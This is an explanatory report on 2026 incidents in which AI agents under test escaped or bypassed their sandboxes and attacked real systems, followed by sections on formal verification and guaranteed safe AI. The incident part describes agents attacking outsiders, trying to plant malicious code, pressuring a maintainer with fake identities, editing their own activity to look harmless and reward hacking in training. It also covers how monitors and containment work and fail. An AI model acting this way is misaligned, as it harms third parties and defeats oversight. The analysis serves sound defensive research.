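These agents crossed a boundary that OpenAI had tested and believed to be sound. The remedy is a better boundary that includes every service the sandbox can reach. OpenAI could also have limited the damage by acting on the signs it had already seen.

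### Anthropic: a connection left open by mistake

Between the end of July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but according to Anthropic, a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, so they did not have to break out of the test environment. A model that attacked an address it treated as fictional could therefore hit a real company.

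To check for more incidents, Anthropic searched its records of earlier runs for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring about past tests, but it depends on one Claude model recognising misconduct by others.

OpenAI reported a similar accident. Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, had meant to keep some hacking exercises offline, but a misconfiguration gave the models access to the public internet.

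The agents did not need to escape from a virtual machine, so a better one would not have helped. Testers need to check that the real network matches the one they planned. For instance, they can try to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox before every run and cancel the run if the connection succeeds. This check barely reduces the test's realism or usefulness.

### The UK institute: access granted and misused

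AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of an exercise with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access because it wanted to know what a capable human attacker could do with the models, and a human attacker can look things up and download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

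AISI counted 19 such actions, which took place between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that people, rather than any technical barrier, had prevented the worst.

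Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, or 21% of its 43, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other, or 3% of its 35. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it left behind. The five other models did nothing of the kind in their 44 combined runs. Even if those runs were independent and typical, they would only show that the group's rate is probably below about 7%.

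None of the agents tried to break out of the virtual machines or attack AISI's own systems. AISI's general security monitoring detected suspicious traffic only after the fact, because nobody had built a monitor to follow the test as it ran. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. The remedy for this kind of failure is to restrict the agent's internet access, for example to a list of sites from which it may download tools, and to monitor how it uses that access.

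Restricting an agent's access makes a test less like a real attack. If testers keep every agent offline, they may underestimate what a criminal could do with the same model. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported in late August that AI laboratories and security firms were reconsidering how to run cyber tests.

### What developers and governments changed

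OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them one by one under new controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while researchers looked for evidence of good behaviour in smaller runs.

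The announcement attributed the changes to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability, the level at which OpenAI's policy called for a pause in development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so it was at least partly keeping a promise it had made before the incident.

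The new rules are based on the assumption that any single part of the system may fail. Untrusted code must run in virtual machines, behind one set of network controls at the sandbox and another around the whole cluster. Taking over one workload or one supporting service should no longer be enough to reach the internet, unless the same flaw defeats both sets of controls. High-risk workloads may access internet content only through a service that provides stored copies. OpenAI applied the strictest rules to Astra and to all hacking-related work, but in August many of those workloads had not yet moved to the new environment. The company acknowledged great cost and long delays to its research.

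It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Researchers in the field of AI control study how well such monitors work when a model may be trying to evade them.

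OpenAI says its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make them better at recognising this sort of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle something new. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and the one on 27 June had already led staff to the right test. OpenAI now expects responders to pause a suspicious run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The alert itself may take 30 minutes to reach them, so an agent could continue for an hour. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

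Anthropic also paused its external hacking tests. It resumed them about a month later with new safeguards, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026).

AISI paused its highest-risk tests until it had tightened controls on internet access, added monitoring that can block an action while a test is running, and reviewed how it designs tests. Testers now have to justify internet access, which used to be the default in hacking tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with further security work to come.

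AISI's sandboxes now have to hold stronger models than they did in July. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had ever built. AISI's access to these models was notable because *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) had reported in September that AISI might not get access to the two companies' new models.

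On 12 November, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Securing AI testing environments*, a guide for anyone running tests like these. The agency advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It also recommends using short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and rehearsing the emergency shutdown. Such a rehearsal might have shown OpenAI that its staff were unsure when to stop a test. The agency also warns testers not to rely solely on instructions to the model or on the model's built-in safeguards.

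The guidance is advice and creates no new duty. AISI takes a similar approach in Britain. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) argues that risks now arise while companies are still developing their models. It proposes that AISI and the industry work out good practices, which could later become formal standards, and says AISI does not want to impose requirements.

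### Faulty tests or misaligned models?

The testers' own accounts contain plenty of evidence that the tests were flawed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident. In some of AISI's runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its task. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted in its account of AISI's findings that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

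Instructions seem to make a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI ran what it describes as preliminary experiments to measure how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. These results suggest that the model was much more dangerous in the test than it would have been in the product, and that simple measures could have prevented most of the attacks.

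But faults in the tests do not fully explain what the agents did. Some of AISI's agents attacked outsiders even in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, and nobody had asked them to deceive anyone. When people publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent behind it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. At OpenAI, one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then found reasons to continue. Others that read the same message board refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, so the test cannot have forced the agents to attack.

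Although the tests had misinformed its models, Anthropic judged their behaviour to be misaligned because, in its view, they pursued their tasks recklessly and gave too little weight to evidence that their surroundings were real. Similarly, a locksmith hired to break into a film set does nothing wrong by forcing the door, but he should stop if he finds a family eating dinner inside. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything in the four cases. AISI has been unable to establish when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and its evidence so far is mixed.

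The two explanations also overlap, because a model can learn to misbehave from a badly built training environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run, examined in OpenAI's investigation, in which agents whose tools were missing or broken increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment, and sometimes earned rewards for it. One agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and was rewarded for completing the task. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the model's later behavior in the hacking tests.

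Hugging Face disclosed the break-in several days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. That order of events is hard to reconcile with some commentators' suspicion, also reported by Pinsent Masons, that the incident was a publicity stunt to show off the models' power. AISI, which reported the worst behaviour by a Claude model, is a government body with no commercial interest in making the models look powerful.

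In most of these cases, either a properly restricted test or a more careful model would have prevented the harm. Testers can do more about the restrictions, because they can check a network connection far more easily than a model's aims. They also can't count on newer models to behave better. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits.

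### Is sandboxing enough?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) harshly criticized how OpenAI had handled its sandbox. He wrote that its staff saw the message board in May and did nothing, and that after the July crash they rebuilt the machine without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew its agents had used, but the agents were back on the internet within days, which supports Green's criticism. The August measures did not end the problem. Green reports that in late September OpenAI paused further reinforcement learning on its latest internal model after catching an agent using an outside chatbot.

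Better maintenance would fix that part of the problem, but not another that Green raises in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, yet they found a shared place to leave instructions, and those instructions changed what other agents did. Green argues that the personal agents people now use, with email or shared documents as the shared place, provide everything needed for a *worm*, an attack that spreads by itself from one system to the next. A malicious message would take over one agent, which would then send the message on to others. According to Green, OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on instructions like these, though nobody has yet seen such a worm outside an experiment.

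If Green is right, putting each agent in its own sandbox is not enough, however secure the sandbox is, because the attack arrives in messages that the agents are supposed to read. A sandbox would still limit the damage, since an agent that has no access to customer data cannot leak it, whoever instructs it. But the messages themselves need another defence. OpenAI is training its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, which again relies on the model's behaviour.

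Agents doing real work are harder to isolate than agents in tests, and the Australian guidance does not cover them. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused outright a year earlier. Anthropic argues that failures have become less likely but could do more damage, and that withholding access means giving up more as agents become able to do the work of a whole team. A tester can disconnect a server agent from the internet and still learn something about it, but a company using the agent for real work needs it to have the connection and the passwords. The company has to rely on keeping the backups out of the agent's reach and having someone ready to switch it off.

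## Formal verification: proving that a system meets a requirement

In July 2026 OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew of in its sandboxes, but its agents soon got out again. Formal verification can prove that a program has no flaws of a stated kind for every possible input, which fixing known flaws cannot do. Engineers have verified a complete operating-system kernel and many small neural networks, but nobody has verified a large language model. These models are far too big for current methods, and nobody has specified exactly what the proof should establish.

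### System, specification and proof

A verification problem has three parts. The *system* must be described mathematically, for example as the text of a program with exact rules for what each instruction does, or as the weights of a neural network with the formulas that combine them. The *specification* states what must always be true of the system. The *proof* is a series of logical steps showing that the system meets the specification.

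Suppose an AI agent runs a company's servers and can delete files only through a small gatekeeper program. The program counts the copies of the file, deletes one if there are at least two, and otherwise refuses. The specification is that no file ever goes from one copy to none. The proof has two cases. If there are c copies and c is at least 2, a deletion leaves c − 1, which is at least 1. If there is only one copy, the program refuses and the copy stays. No single command can remove the last copy, so no sequence of commands can either, whatever the agent's reasons for sending them.

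The company could still lose a file. If two commands arrive at the same moment, the program might count two copies when it checks each command, then delete both. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that commands arrive one at a time, which isn't always true of the running system. The agent could also overwrite the last copy with blanks without violating the specification, because the number of copies stays the same. Engineers can fix both problems, but only if they anticipate them.

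For larger systems, engineers need software to handle the proof. A *proof assistant* checks every step of a proof that someone has written. An *automatic verifier* searches for the proof on its own, which works only for narrower questions. The best-known verified kernel relies mainly on a proof assistant, while most work on neural networks uses automatic verifiers.

### What the seL4 proofs cover and what they assume

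seL4 is a very small kernel that its developers designed for verification. Like other kernels, it decides which program may use which part of the computer's memory. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, puts the original version at 8,700 lines of the programming language C, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof itself took 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages. The whole project, including the design of the kernel and the invention of new tools, took about 25 person-years.

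The first layer of proof establishes that the C code does exactly what the specification describes. Because the specification itself could be insecure, a second layer establishes that a kernel built to it stops programs from changing one another's data, blocking one another's resources or reading one another's secrets without permission. A third layer deals with the compiler, the program that translates C into processor instructions. Heiser (2026) points out that the compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably contains bugs. The team therefore checks the compiler's output against the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

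Not every type of processor has all three layers. The seL4 project announced in 2026 that it had completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors.

All of these proofs depend on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. The main ones are in the table.

| Assumption | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on Arm) are correct | This code handles entry to the kernel and direct access to the hardware |
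| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct state | The proofs apply only once the kernel is running |
| The hardware works as its mathematical model describes | A faulty chip or a cosmic ray can change the memory |
| Devices that access memory directly are absent or behave properly | Such a device could overwrite the kernel |
| The hardware model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | It does not include timing channels (this affects only the proof about secrets) |

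The developers know that the last assumption is false. A program can pass on a secret by making another program run slightly faster or slower, which is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. The proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels like this one. Sison (2026) describes work to extend the proofs to timing channels, but the extended proofs will hold only on processors that give the kernel suitable controls.

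The assumption about devices matters for AI because graphics processors access memory directly. A company running a model on seL4 would have to verify the software that operates its graphics processors, or the proofs would no longer apply. Running an agent's commands in a sandbox on seL4 would be easier because the sandbox usually doesn't need a graphics processor.

Experience suggests that the proofs work. The seL4 project reports that since 2009 nobody has found a departure from the specification in the verified code. It also reports that in the same period its developers found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, and small ones in every kind of code that the proofs assume is correct. There is independent evidence for another verified program, the C compiler CompCert. Researchers who tested compilers with random programs found translation errors in every other compiler they tried.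 About six years of processor time revealed none in the version of CompCert then under development.

Verified software takes a lot of work to change. When the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, updating the proofs took around a person-year, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). The paper also cites a study of large verification projects, including seL4, which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. AI may be reducing the work that verification takes. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), two researchers report verifying xv6, a small teaching kernel, in 102 days with AI agents whose subscriptions cost less than $3,000.

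### A network with two units

Unlike a kernel, which people write and can explain line by line, a neural network is a long calculation whose numbers come from training, and nobody can read off what each number does. Verifiers therefore treat the network as a formula and work out how large or small its output can get.

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. One unit computes max(0, a − b), which is a − b if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The other computes max(0, b − a). The output is their sum. Suppose we want to prove that the output is never more than 1.5.

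The simplest method is to bound each unit separately. The difference a − b is largest when a = 1 and b = 0, so the first unit is at most 1. By the same reasoning with a and b swapped, the second is also at most 1. Their sum is therefore at most 2, which is true but too loose to prove the claim. Bounding the units separately leaves out the fact that they can't both be large, since the first is large only when a is bigger than b, and the second only when b is bigger than a.

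We can recover this fact by splitting the problem into two cases:

- If a ≥ b, then b − a is zero or negative, so the second unit gives 0. The output is a − b, which is at most 1.
- If a < b, then a − b is negative, so the first unit gives 0. The output is b − a, which is also at most 1.

One of the two cases always applies, so the output never exceeds 1, which proves the claim. The output reaches 1 when a = 1 and b = 0, so 1 is the exact maximum.

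Bounding each unit separately is sound, meaning it never approves a false claim, but incomplete, meaning it can fail to confirm a true one, as it does here. With enough splitting, the method also becomes complete. This is possible despite the theorem that no program can check every other program, because a network like this one does a fixed number of calculations and always stops.

This method becomes difficult with more units because the number of cases can double with each one. Units of this type, called ReLUs, are either on and pass their value along, or off and give 0. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, and its maximum is easy to find. In the example, one split showed whether both units were on because both depend on a − b. Usually a split does this for only one unit, and each case then has to be split again for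 the next. Ten units can require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, and twenty can require more than a million.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of networks with 300 units each, although 300 units could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check one by one. Earlier tools that handled whole networks had managed 10 to 20 units.

The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its engineers originally stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's computers. They found that 45 small networks, taking up less than three megabytes, could replace it. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.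 Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but between any two tested situations there are infinitely many others.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving large sets of linear equations and inequalities. It starts with values that may break the rules, such as an output of 0.5 from a unit that should give 0, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into separate on and off cases only if that unit has needed repair five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about a tenth of the units, they didn't need to split the rest, because each remaining unit could only be on or could only be off.

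They checked ten properties. For all 42 networks tested on one property, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, under the conditions they specified. Checking another property, about distant and slower aircraft, took more than four days of computing and still timed out on four of the 45 networks. On one network, they found an input for which the advice differed from the original table's, and the engineers planned to retrain that network.

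In one case, the specification turned out to be wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The researchers later decided that this behavior was acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so they might continue an earlier turn. If even a rule about two aircraft can be wrong, rules about more complicated situations will need a lot of checking.

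Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is *NP-complete*. This means, roughly, that a violation is easy to check once somebody has found it, but that no known method can quickly tell, for every network, whether there is one. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In these puzzles, each statement is true (1) or false (0), and each condition requires at least one of three statements to be true. A single unit can test a condition on the statements q₁, q₂ and q₃ by computing

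1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if any of them is true and 0 if none is. (If the condition needs a statement to be false, 1 − q takes the place of q.) Adding up the results for n conditions gives n only if all of them hold. A fast method for deciding whether any network's output can reach a given value would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists believe that this is impossible.

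The result concerns the worst case, and practical networks are often much easier to verify. The ACAS Xu properties are now a standard exercise. The original checks took from seconds to days, but a yearly competition for network verifiers now allows about two minutes for each. MathWorks includes a ready-made example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, with its commercial engineering software.

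### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Most of this improvement comes from better bounds, which make many splits unnecessary. Newer verifiers give each unit a maximum that depends on the inputs, rather than a fixed one. In the two-unit network, the difference z = a − b lies between −1 and 1. Over that range, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. The first unit is therefore at most (a − b + 1)/2, and the second is at most (b − a + 1)/2. When we add these bounds, a and b cancel out and leave exactly 1. This proves the claim without any splitting, because the bounds preserve the fact that one unit falls as the other rises.

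Verifiers carry such lines through a network layer by layer, a method called *bound propagation*. The method is fast, especially on graphics processors, but the lines are only approximate. At z = 0, for instance, the line allows a value of 0.5 while the unit gives 0. In a network with many layers, these gaps add up, and eventually the bound is too loose to prove anything.

The verifier then uses *branch and bound*. It splits the problem in two, either by treating one unit as on and then as off or by dividing the range of an input, and calculates new bounds for each half. These are tighter because each half allows less variation. If the bounds prove the claim for one half, the verifier splits only the other. Most tools also search directly for an input that violates the claim, since finding one makes further splitting unnecessary. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, adds a step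 that uses the bounds to remove parts of the input range already known to be safe. The competition team behind this method reports that it can more than halve the running time on some controller-stability problems.

### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared such tools every year since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in the previous five competitions. It correctly answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182.

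SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that looks for violations and calculates bounds but never branches, gives some idea of how much branching helps. It found 1,007 violations, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer of the tests, which explains part of the difference.

Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 correct answers and none that the organisers counted as wrong. Its makers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Nobody has proved Vibecheck itself correct, and the same is true of most handwritten verifiers.

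Most of these tools are sound in theory, but their implementations have bugs. The organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 58 for nnenum and one for the winner. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time.

False proofs are the wrong answers that matter most for safety, and they are also the hardest to catch. If a tool reports a violation, the organisers can check it by running the network on the input. If it reports a proof, they accept it unless another tool finds a valid violation, so an error that every tool makes could go unnoticed. The competition does include some questions whose designers know the answers in advance, such as 100 networks built from logic puzzles, half of which have a solution. The organisers plan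 to explore using such answers to decide which tools are right. In the longer term, they want tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do.

Rounding is another source of error. Most verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round after almost every step, and different computers may round differently. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. A proof about the exact network may therefore not hold for the program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tries to solve this problem by verifying the program's code, including its rounding. The largest networks in its test set have 170,000 parameters (learned numbers).

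The largest network in the competition is VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 18 questions about it range from changes to a single pixel to small changes in all 150,528 numbers in the image. The winning tool must have answered at least some of them, because it scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 points and no set of questions was worth more than 100. But the number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. Another network has up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a tool has much less variation to consider.

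Much smaller networks can also be too hard to verify. In one test, α,β-CROWN had to determine whether small changes to a picture could change the answers of six image classifiers, which their developers had trained to be easier to verify. It ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 questions and left 2,994 (5%) unsettled. This kind of training also reduces accuracy. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of the same test pictures right, while one of these six got 84% right. For 66% of the pictures, the verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 in each colour value would alter the right answer. When the developers trained the same type of network to withstand changes four times as large, these figures fell to 57% and 35%.

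### Why nobody has verified a language model

Language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. One of the competition's test sets consists of two small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each has two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and its designers replaced a standard component to make it easier to verify. A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times as large. Proof assistants have trouble even with networks much smaller than language models. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing down a network with tens of millions of parameters in a proof assistant may crash it.

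Faster computers and better bounds may eventually help verify larger systems, but they won't supply a specification. Verifiers of image classifiers avoid this problem by proving *local robustness*, which means that the network gives the same answer for every picture within a small distance of a given one. This property can be stated exactly in numbers, but it is much weaker than what people want, which is for the network to recognise a stop sign whenever there is one. It covers only pictures close to the chosen ones, and a network that is wrong about a chosen picture can still be locally robust if it gives the same wrong answer for all the nearby ones.

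Even a useful kind of closeness is hard to define for text. Adding "not" to a sentence changes little of its wording but reverses its meaning, while two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. "Harmless" is harder still to define, because it depends on what the reader does. A nurse and a poisoner might ask the same question about the lethal dose of a drug and get the same answer, which would be harmless only when given to the nurse. A formula for harmlessness would need facts about the reader that the text doesn't contain.

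Developers could train a second network to flag harmful text and then try to prove that the language model never produces text that this network would flag. That specification is exact, but any harmful answer the second network misses would count as safe. Russell and colleagues noted that even for ordinary software, writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

Researchers have had more success with small components that work alongside a language model. The competition's safeNLP questions, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, concern two classifiers that could filter the messages a chatbot receives. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. The other deals with medical questions. To test a classifier, the researchers took a sentence and varied it without changing its meaning, for instance by adding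 typos or having a language model rephrase it. A separate network turned each version into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the smallest box containing all these lists.

The proof covers infinitely many points, whereas a test covers only the sentences somebody has tried. But a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the network that produces the numbers, which is much larger than the classifiers, each with only 128 units in its hidden layer. Even a perfect proof would establish only that the filter recognises the question, and the chatbot could still lie in reply.

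### Are partial proofs worth having?

The software around a model is easier to specify than the model's behaviour. Requirements such as "this program cannot read that program's memory" and "no command removes the last copy of a file" are exact and don't depend on a definition of harm. Russell and colleagues argued in 2015 that verified software and hardware at the lowest level could eliminate large classes of bugs in any kind of AI system, and that this would become more valuable as the systems became more powerful.

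Formal verification is useful, especially for containment, because a proof about a kernel covers every program that could run on it, including programs written by an attacker much cleverer than the people who wrote the proof. The attacker's extra intelligence helps only against the proof's assumptions. Defenders can therefore concentrate on a short list, such as a few hundred lines of assembly code and the behaviour of the hardware, instead of searching millions of lines for a flaw.

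Companies already use verified components in products. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof assistant, describes two examples. Amazon uses a verified program to add random noise to statistics, which hides information about individual people. Researchers are also verifying parts of Microsoft's main cryptographic library, working directly on the engineers' code while it is still changing. Cryptography is well suited to verification because its specifications are already mathematical.

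A proof about part of a system can mislead people into trusting the whole system. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises an experiment by Tobias Philipp in which an AI agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software. An automatic tool proved 49,280 statements about the code, but the code still had several critical defects that none of those statements covered. A buyer who heard only the number of proved statements might have thought the software was safe.

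A verified kernel would also not have prevented some of the accidents of 2026. In the tests that Anthropic's partner ran, a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, so nobody had to break through a barrier. seL4 comes with a verified tool that sets up a system exactly according to a written description. If that description includes an internet connection by mistake, the tool will provide one, so somebody still has to check that the description matches what the testers intended.

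## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs about a system's effects on the world

Proofs about software mostly concern what happens inside a computer, but much of the harm people fear from AI would happen outside it. If an AI controls part of an electricity grid, a proof that its program never crashes does not show that customers will have power, because that also depends on the power lines, the weather and demand. *Guaranteed safe AI* is a research programme that tries to extend proofs to a system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the programme and set out its general scheme. Its 17 authors include Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who helped write the 2015 research agenda, and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex.

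Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They want AI developers to make a similar move, from trying systems out to calculating what they will do.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The scheme has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the actions meet the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the chance that they don't.

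Suppose a town gets its electricity from a local gas plant, which can produce up to 80 megawatts (MW), and through two lines from the national grid. Every hour an AI proposes how much the plant should produce. Imported electricity is cheaper, so an AI that minimises costs will keep the plant's output low. The three parts could look like this:

- **World model:** the town will use between 120 and 150 MW in the next hour. The two lines share equally whatever the plant does not supply. At most one line will fail, and the other will then carry everything.
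- **Specification:** no line ever carries more than 100 MW.
- **Verifier:** a program that calculates the largest load a line could carry and refuses any proposal that allows more than 100 MW.

If the AI proposes 40 MW, the worst case is 150 − 40 = 110 MW on a single line, so the verifier rejects the proposal. If it proposes 60 MW, the worst case is 90 MW, and the verifier approves it. The load rises with demand, so checking the highest demand covers every lower demand in the range. The check does not depend on how or why the AI chose the number.

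Real grids are much harder, especially if a neural network adjusts them continuously. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann suggests training a network to find a *certificate*, a mathematical object whose existence implies that the system is safe. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of a system, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number keeps falling until the system reaches its resting state, the system must settle down. Such a function can be very hard to find but is much easier to check.

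The proof for the town holds only while the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to account for this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong in each step, a system that meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the chance that demand leaves its range or both lines fail is at most one in 100,000 in any hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the lines will stay within their limit all year with a probability of at least 0.99999^8,760, or about 92%. Engineers have to estimate the figure of one in 100,000 from records of demand and line failures, because it can't come from the proof.

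Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Each part has its own scale, so Level 3 in one column does not correspond to Level 3 in another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
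| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties | Tests that fill in a template at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
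| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI writes and people audit in full | Attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same search, starting where failures seem likeliest |
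| 8 | | | The same, with a known measure of what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the chance of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above. One system can use world models at different levels. The flow of power through the town's lines follows well-known physics, so a model of it might reach Level 4, but demand depends on people, and a model of it would be hard to get to Level 3.

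### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger proposal

A year earlier, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had proposed building proofs into the world's machines. *Proof-carrying code*, an idea from the 1990s, is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. *Provably compliant hardware* would run only such code. A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks a set of rules before a device acts, and a *meta-contract* controls how people may change those rules, for instance by a vote. The gas plant's controls would reject any setting without a valid proof, whether it came from the AI, a hacker or the company's director.

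They apply this to a terrorist group that wants to use AI to make and spread a deadly virus. The AI would not release a design without a proof that the design was safe for humans. Graphics processors would not run an uncertified AI, laboratory machines would not make the DNA, and drones would not take off to spread the virus. The attack would have to get past all of these checks.

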